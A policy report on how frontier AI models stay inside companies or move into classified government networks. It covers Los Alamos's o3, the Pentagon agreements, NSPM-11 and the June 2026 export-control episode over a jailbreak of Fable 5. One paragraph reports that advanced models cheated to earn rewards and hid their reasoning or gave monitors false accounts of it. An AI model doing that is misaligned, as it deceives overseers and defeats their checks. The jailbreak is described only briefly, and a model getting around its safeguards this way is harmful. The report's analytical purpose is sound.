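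They expect a growing number of models to stay inside companies, possibly for as long as the models are in use, but they admit the evidence is limited. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, so that model was delayed rather than withheld permanently. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. The Anthropic case shows what a developer can lose by waiting, since OpenAI launched first and made its chatbot a household name.

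Developers now say that their models make their own staff much more productive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report of an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview. Not all of this gain belongs under I, because Anthropic's engineers would have been just as productive if the company had sold the model to everyone on the same day. The paper counts models as internally deployed even if they are also available outside the company, because excluding them would miss many that are used for important internal work.

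The same goes for the special versions that staff use. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can edit experimental code and launch training runs. A company can give its engineers these versions and sell a more restricted one to customers.

A company that is the sole user of its model gains computing power and a head start. Researchers cannot use chips that are busy serving customers, and in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was so short of chips that it bought expensive computing under short-term contracts, which it gave as the main reason for its operating loss. The head start could be worth more. If exclusive use brought the next model forward by three months, and that model added $20 billion a year, the gain would be $5 billion, enough to cancel the added revenue in the earlier example. Nobody outside the companies can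 check whether such a figure is realistic. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors without it. If that plan works, the incentive to keep models internal will grow even without legal pressure.

### Why a withheld model may stay inside the company

A company that holds back a model benefits immediately from using it internally. To earn government income as well, it needs an agency willing to buy the model, staff with security clearances, and a version that runs on the agency's secure computers. It also has to accept the agency's views on how to use the model.

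The law also regulates internal use no more strictly than a sale to an agency, since California's transparency report is probably required for the sale but not for a model the developer keeps to itself. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators can learn little about an internal model from other sources. When a model is on the market, users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart, but none of this happens with an internal model. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

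Stix and colleagues are more hopeful about existing law. They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly include internal use. But a regulator or court would have to adopt the broad readings, and would first need to learn that an internal model existed.

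Staff at the leading companies are already discussing internal-only use. Some insiders in the debate Mills described would go further and stop training new models, because they doubt that anyone can control them. Models trained by trial and error were getting better at cheating to earn their rewards, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, but also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

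Anthropic has a point, and it also applies to legal safety. Mills attributes some of the industry's worst incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. Victims of such incidents can sue, so using a model only internally lowers a developer's legal costs but doesn't eliminate them.

Some people told Mills about an arrangement between release and withdrawal, in which companies would keep their most capable models internal and offer outsiders products built with them, for business, science or mathematics. A company could sell a drug candidate or a finished piece of software without giving customers access to the model that produced it, and so earn part of R without a release. Outside testers would see the products but not the model, much as if it ran on a classified network.

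A model that starts out internal could still reach an agency later. The government might offer to buy it, or require the company to hand it over. Keeping the model internal for a long time would make that easier, because there would be no public customers to object.

### Commercial pressure to release

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) adds that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company could afford to hold back one model, but not to keep doing so, because the remaining $825 billion is more than five times its reserves and most of it will have to come from customers. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about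 $600 million between the second and third quarters. If prices keep falling, Anthropic will need to sell more each year just to keep its revenue steady.

Competitors limit what a developer can achieve by holding a model back. According to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies might have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months and might release them with weaker safeguards. If so, a developer that withdrew a model into a government programme would lose sales and keep that level of capability from the public for a year at most, until other companies offered it.

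A law binding every developer equally would remove this pressure only if it forbade release, because then nobody would lose customers to a rival by obeying it. If the law merely made release expensive, each developer would still gain by being the only one to release a better model, because it could take everyone else's customers. To deter release, the legal cost would have to exceed that gain, which is probably larger than the gain from releasing into a crowded market. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants the rest of the industry to slow down too, as one would expect of a company in this position.

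Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, also put pressure on any developer that holds a model back. Once the weights are public, no developer or government can recall them. PitchBook thinks open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek have narrowed the gap in benchmark scores but do not match the support and integration that large customers pay for. At least in the short run, then, these models do more to guarantee continued public access to capable AI than to threaten Anthropic's sales.

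Staff have reasons both for and against holding a model back. Employees own shares, which are worth more when the company sells more, but the employees in Mills's account worried that their companies would release too much. Moving a model onto a classified network would raise other objections. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Security clearances are also generally open only to US citizens, so many of the researchers who built a model could not keep working with the classified version.

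Anthropic's shareholders may have less power to force a release than those of an ordinary company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The directors could therefore lawfully withhold a profitable model, though the company would still have to pay for its data centres.

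### Does regulation drive AI out of sight?

The full claim, that liability and state regulation will push the best models into secret government programmes, is hard to find in print, and so is a direct rebuttal. Writers make the related arguments that regulation keeps models inside companies and that it moves AI development abroad.

AI Futures Notes makes the first of these, and the release calculation supports the direction of the effect, because a duty that begins at release raises L without changing I. The size of the effect is less clear. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months when none of the present AI laws in California, New York or the EU were in force, so long internal periods can occur without legal pressure. Stix and colleagues attribute them to competition and the value of automated research. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and Anthropic still released Fable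 5 to the public that year. This is weak evidence against the argument, because SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation and companies might respond differently to a liability of $10 billion.

The second argument appears among the risks that Anthropic listed for investors. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, summarises Anthropic's warning that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop and grow faster. Lawyers write such lists to cover whatever might go wrong, so the warning is not a forecast, and a company that would prefer lighter rules has an interest in giving it. If the warning is right, a developer that withdrew its best model from the market would lose customers to foreign competitors, which makes withdrawal more expensive and a move into secret government work less attractive. But the same facts might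 lead officials to decide that a model too valuable to share with China should stay under government control, even if the legal burden on public release were light.

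## How frontier models enter classified government networks

A developer supplying a model for classified use must put it on a network with no connection to the public internet. It can deliver a copy of the weights to a government-owned computer, or run the model in a data centre that a cloud company has built for classified work. This choice largely determines who can monitor or change the model afterwards.

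### Contract and security approval

The agency and the developer first sign a contract that sets out what the agency may do with the model, where the model will run and who may alter it. Signing does not transfer the model, and the developer keeps full control until the model is installed. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, the company was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

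Security officials then have to approve the system that will hold the model. The Defense Department grades cloud systems by "impact level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data, and level 6 is for data classified up to Secret. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense. The officials check how the system stores data, who can log in and how an intruder might get in. They need to know how the system is built but not how the developer trained the model, and their security review is different from a test of the model's behaviour.

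Approval can be slow even for unclassified work. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its more than 3 million staff, service members and contractors, with Google's Gemini. On 9 February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its own product would follow. Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, that it would launch early the next month. ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, describes months of security testing before the launch, though security may not explain all of the delay. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three products on the platform have clearance for level 5. None of them is in classified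 use there.

### The delivery of o3 to Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico received its copy of an OpenAI model by hand. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there. Scientists at Los Alamos and the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances.

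Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, delivered the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases in May 2025. OpenAI had released o3 to paying customers the month before, but they could only send it questions over the internet and never received the weights. Anyone who stole the briefcases could have run the model without OpenAI's knowledge, given enough computing power.

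Los Alamos National Laboratory had said from the start that Venado would move to a classified network. On 28 August 2025, it announced that the machine had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3 for national security research, such as work on how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Vox dates the move to August and reports that scientists had used the model for a wide range of research before then. If so, o3's weights were installed while Venado was still unclassified, and the laboratory later moved the whole machine to the classified network.

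Once the machine was on the classified network, OpenAI could not monitor, update or switch off this copy of the model from its own offices, the way it can with ChatGPT. Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses a chatbot, but the laboratory's computers form a closed system, so anyone installing a newer model has to bring the weights inside. Laboratory staff control the hardware, which gives them the technical means to alter the model, whatever the contract permits. OpenAI's cleared researchers can advise, but they depend on the laboratory for access. When Vox's reporter visited in January 2026, officials would not let him question the model himself.

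The laboratory called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 to the public three weeks before the August announcement. The weapons scientists were therefore using an older model than the one available to anyone with a ChatGPT account. The public did lose computing power, because the move cut off several unclassified research projects that had been running on Venado. Partly for that reason, the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the weapons, presented the plans in July 2026, with Hewlett Packard Enterprise as the builder and NVIDIA as the supplier of the computing platform (NNSA, 2026).

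Storing model weights at a weapons laboratory carries a security risk too. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that an intruder looking for commercial AI secrets there might also pick up intelligence about nuclear work.

### Access through a classified cloud

OpenAI chose a different arrangement for the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones or vehicles. OpenAI runs the safety software around the model, including classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), which it can update. The company says it has not supplied a model without safety training or with its "guardrails off".

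A soldier or analyst with a clearance and a need to know can use such a model but can't change it. The cloud company's cleared staff maintain the computers. OpenAI's cleared engineers help the department, and some of its safety researchers have clearances so they can take part. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that the department respects the contract's limits. These researchers are independent of the department, but they work for OpenAI, which is being paid for the work. They also could not publish what they learned from classified use or discuss it with uncleared colleagues.

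OpenAI's contract with the department allows "all lawful purposes", subject to limits. The department may not let the system independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, or deliberately use it for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI added the surveillance wording on 2 March 2026, three days after the deal, along with an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the system. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks its terms.

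How firmly these limits bind the department depends on their wording. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, even if the government later relaxes them. The published text cites the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but only for testing weapons that use AI. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so a government lawyer could argue that the limit changes if the policy does.

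The two routes differ most in how updates are made. In the cloud, OpenAI can retrain a classifier and have its cleared staff install the new version. At Los Alamos, it would need the laboratory's cooperation to make any change. In either case, the public cannot tell which version is running or when it last changed.

### Which companies had classified deployments by late 2026

The largest group of agreements was made in May 2026 between eight companies and the Pentagon. The agreements cover level 6 and 7 networks and permit "lawful operational use", according to the War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Some of the companies mainly supply cloud computing or chips, so the eight agreements do not necessarily provide eight frontier models. The announcement gave no model names or starting dates, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to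 deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the department would use the tools.

| Company | What is public about classified use | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 on Venado from 2025; Pentagon agreements in February and May 2026 | Laboratories: review of nuclear uses. Pentagon: lawful purposes with the limits above, cloud only |
| SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok | Agreement of May 2026 | Lawful operational use |
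| Google | Agreement of May 2026 | Lawful operational use |
| Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models | Agreement of May 2026 | Lawful operational use |
| NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Agreements of May 2026, covering chips, cloud services or models | Lawful operational use |
| Anthropic | Authorised in July 2025; by September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to remove its models | Anthropic sought bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons |

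The evidence that a model was running is stronger for some companies than for others. Los Alamos has confirmed that it used o3. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that the department was using OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools for military purposes before May, and that the new agreements extended them to everyday operations. For Google and Reflection, the May announcement shows only permission and intent. In *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, Martin (2026) expected ChatGPT and other systems to replace Claude on the classified networks after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

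This list is bound to be incomplete, because intelligence agencies publish much less about their suppliers than the Defense Department does, and a company that works for them may not be allowed to say so.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is the main policy on AI in national security work. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. It groups its policy under adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

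On adoption, agencies must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". They had 120 days, until early October 2026, to rewrite their buying procedures so they could bring in new models quickly from several suppliers. The stated aim was "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce, which implies that the White House thought the public had better models.

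Under the adaptation policy, agencies are to start from commercial or open-source technology. If security or mission needs rule out a commercial product, an agency may use a customised version or develop its own AI. The memorandum therefore permits models that exist only inside government, but as exceptions. It also calls for a plan for new high-security AI computing facilities, which would make such models easier to build.

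Assurance requires agencies to make certain, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that a mission depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A copy like the one at Los Alamos meets most of this requirement because OpenAI can't reach it from outside. The cloud arrangement is harder to reconcile with it. If OpenAI updated a classifier so that the model began refusing a type of request, an official could call that a material modification or a way of preventing use. OpenAI could seek approval for each change, but it would then lose the "full discretion" over its safety software that it claimed in February.

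The memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end the contracts and subcontracted work of companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House. In a note to clients, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four policies to become contract requirements. That would leave developers less room to negotiate terms like OpenAI's.

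The accountability policy forbids agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or ideological bias, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum creates no legal rights against the government, so nobody can sue to enforce it.

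The memorandum's published text does not direct agencies to keep a model from the public, and it does not mention product liability or state AI laws. But the memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, and outsiders cannot know what the annex contains.

### Copies, modified versions and secret capabilities

News that a model is "on a classified network" can mean that an agency has a copy of a public model, a version modified for secret use, or a capability that exists nowhere else. Only the third could be the predicted shift of the most capable models from public to classified use.

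There is good public evidence that classified networks run copies of commercial models. Los Alamos used o3 while customers could use it too, and kept using it after the public had something newer. A copy can still do work that nobody outside can do, because the laboratory can give it data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and that data was secret long before language models existed.

The evidence for modified versions comes mostly from the developers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers that it said would refuse less often when given classified material. OpenAI has said that other developers "reduced or removed" their guardrails for national security work, though it said this while defending its own contract against a competitor's. A version that refuses less may be more useful to an analyst and more dangerous if misused, without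 being any more intelligent. If the developer still sells a version of similar ability to everyone, the public cannot see the changes but still has most of the capability. Heavy retraining on secret data could eventually produce a model that no public model matches, and it would be very hard for outsiders to tell when an agency had such a model.

The public record so far contains plans and permissions for a secret general-purpose model more capable than any public one, but no confirmed example. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), an August fact sheet seeking sustained investment, proposes to build "frontier-class AI models" using the laboratory's data, including its unique weapons-testing data. Building such a model would not take one away from the public, because no company could lawfully sell a model trained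 on that data.

The government's own computers also look small for training frontier models. Vox puts Venado's speed at about 10 quintillion (10¹⁹) calculations a second. At that rate it would need nearly four months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Training runs achieve only a fraction of a machine's peak speed, so a real run would probably take a year or more, and three laboratories would have to do without the machine during that time. Newer machines will shorten this. Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Vox that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

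Officials who want bigger budgets have a reason to say that they are behind, and a successful secret programme would stay hidden. A developer could also train a model in its own data centres and hand it over quietly. The size of government computers would not show such a handover, and neither would the Pentagon's May announcement, because it did not name the models. Executive Order 14409 also gives the government early access to models, but its lead over the public ends when the developer releases them.

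## What happened when the US government restricted public models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off two new models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. For a time, only organisations that officials had approved could use some of the best models, which makes this the closest thing so far to a direct test of the claim. But the pressure came from officials worried about cyberattacks, not from lawsuits, fines or transparency laws. The episode can therefore show where a model goes once its release is stopped, but not whether legal costs alone would stop it.

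| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| 26 June | The department lets named organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The department withdraws its controls |
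| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| 9 July | Date OpenAI set for the public launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 4 August | The White House shows selected companies its finished review framework |
| 30 October | The government refuses to release the framework |

### Executive Order 14409

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces Trump's executive order to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped it in May, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. On 2 June, Trump signed a milder version that gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*,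 2026).

The test for a covered frontier model considers only cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below it. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its next model is to the threshold.

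Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies, and can work with officials to choose the trusted partners. The government gets up to 30 days of access before the model is released to those partners, and the order does not limit how long the partners can then have the model before the public does.

Another part of the order widens access by requiring officials to help federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. This part is evidently meant to give many defenders access to these models, though not necessarily everyone.

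Section 3(c) says that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models, but it does not rule out requiring one under other laws. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under those laws, including export control law, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

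At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

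Officials call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. It lets the department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, but it had never used one so broadly.

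Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, among them China and Russia.

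The second provision is an odd basis for this letter because it concerns particular countries, while the licence requirement applied equally to a nurse in Canada and an intelligence officer in Russia.

As written, the order let Americans keep using both models, but they lost access because it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. A company that already knew its customers' citizenship could have kept serving the Americans.

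Access came back in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to exempt the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) describes the beneficiaries as major US firms and government agencies. Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, stayed unavailable for a few more days, which makes sense only if the officials trusted the approved users more than the safeguards.

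The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government acted because it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak made the model work as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after the company refused.

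Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It understood the technique to be asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

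Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added on 30 June that, in one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and sends whatever it blocks to an older model.

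Those tests are good evidence about the specific examples in Amazon's report. If a much weaker model can write the same exploit, taking Fable 5 off the market doesn't keep the exploit from anyone. The tests are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because Anthropic chose them and had billions of dollars of business at stake. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the department's experts had a high opinion of the safeguards that its Secretary had found inadequate on 12 June.

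### Does using a model remotely count as an export?

Fable 5's weights stayed on servers under Anthropic's control and were not sent abroad. Customers sent questions to the model and received answers. Whether the Commerce Department had the power to act depends largely on whether that exchange is an export.

US law defines "export" broadly. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in California, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights fit this rule fairly well because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected hardly anyone besides Anthropic's foreign engineers.

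The department needs another argument to cover ordinary users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that it might rely on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. If access lets a competitor extract the model's abilities, giving access arguably amounts to a transfer. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. Rozenshtein offers a different theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build hacking software might qualify. That theory would support a control on dangerous answers more readily than a ban on every answer.

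The arguments against are stronger, at least under the regulations as they stood in June. The Commerce Department's export bureau said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export when the customer receives neither the technology nor its source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that they are still on the bureau's website. The bureau added in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release of it.

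The comparison with ordinary software also weakens the distillation argument. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source with enough effort. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not bring Fable 5's answers under the rule.

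Congress has also acted as though the department lacks this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill is some evidence that existing law does not clearly give the department this power, though a court would not treat an unfinished bill as proof, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

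On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never have to rule on the order. However, the department has not given up the power it asserted.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, though OpenAI received no letter of this kind. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

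On 26 June about 20 companies received GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages, but with looser limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company had spent the previous month describing the model to officials, so they already knew about it when they asked for the limits.

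OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* objected to this kind of government process as a "long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It also argued that the model was less dangerous than officials might fear. In tests on two web browsers, the strongest version found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still accepted the limits because it thought cooperation was the surest way to a broad release.

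CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the go-ahead, and that night the company set the public launch for 9 July. But a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to launch. That is literally true, because no statute or order stopped OpenAI from releasing the model to everyone on 26 June.

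### The framework of August

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents. The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold but not the framework, so many people had expected to read it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 4 August those three, Meta, Nvidia and others went through the text at the White House and agreed to the arrangement.

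Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, only some employees may use them, and detailed logs record who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. A model that a company never intends to release could therefore escape review. The America First Policy Institute had made the same complaint about the order itself.

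The framework's review applies to closed models that developers sell access to, but not to models with published weights. If the review became burdensome, companies would have some reason to publish their weights, which is the opposite of the predicted move into classified use. This incentive is probably weak for the largest developers, because their revenue depends on keeping their weights private.

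Smaller companies complained that they could not follow rules they had not seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner membership as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America, although people outside the administration, including companies hoping to join, did not understand the programme.

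The framework's text was still secret in early November. The government had told Protect Democracy, a campaign group that had sued for the records, that it would release none of the 30 it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of these records, which shows that the framework is seven pages long. The index also lists 28 messages, sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, that name partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. Government-approved early access therefore continued for at least ten weeks after GPT-5.6 became public.

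### Who had the models while the public did not

| Model | Time without public access | Who could use it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July, about 19 days | No customers; CAISI tested the safeguards |
| Mythos 5 | Never on public release | Selected partners until 12 June; no customers until 26 June; then approved US organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July, 13 days | About 20 approved companies |

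As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's models went almost entirely out of use for the first two weeks after the letter, rather than moving from the public to the government. The order did not bar American officials, so an agency could have used one secretly during that time, but nothing public suggests that any did.

On 26 June, a closed but unclassified government channel opened for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, and officials controlled who could use it. Most of the known users were companies, which could compare the models with others and complain to their developers. The public was without GPT-5.6 for less than two weeks. Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos 5 because it never meant to offer that version to everyone, but under the new channel officials chose the users instead. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on whether the remaining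 Glasswing partners, some of them foreign, could regain access to the model.

The public regained nearly all the capability it had lost, except for the harmless coding help that Fable 5's new classifier blocks. The government's gains were more lasting. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it promised officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside their testers, a significant amount of computing power, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Some of these commitments built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so they can't all be attributed to the June order.

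Both companies used what influence they had to get back to the public market. Neither is known to have offered the government exclusive use of a model in exchange for relief. The release calculation would lead us to expect this from companies with so much revenue at stake, but 19 days is too short to show how they would respond to a restriction lasting years.

Liability would also work differently. A company facing lawsuits can pay damages and keep selling its model, whereas Anthropic could not lawfully keep serving foreign customers without a licence, even if it paid a fee. Anthropic could also negotiate with the officials who had imposed the restriction to lift it, but negotiating with the White House would not make thousands of injured customers drop their claims. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether legal costs would cause a developer to withdraw a model, and better evidence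 about what the government does with a model that its developer has had to withdraw.

### The argument over de facto licensing

Commentators on both the right and the left think the government now licenses frontier models in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, said so on the day of OpenAI's limited release. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did, and that OpenAI complied after seeing what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI said it cooperated because that was the surest way to a wide release. Its explanation is consistent with the commentators' view, since a company that has to satisfy officials before it can launch is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

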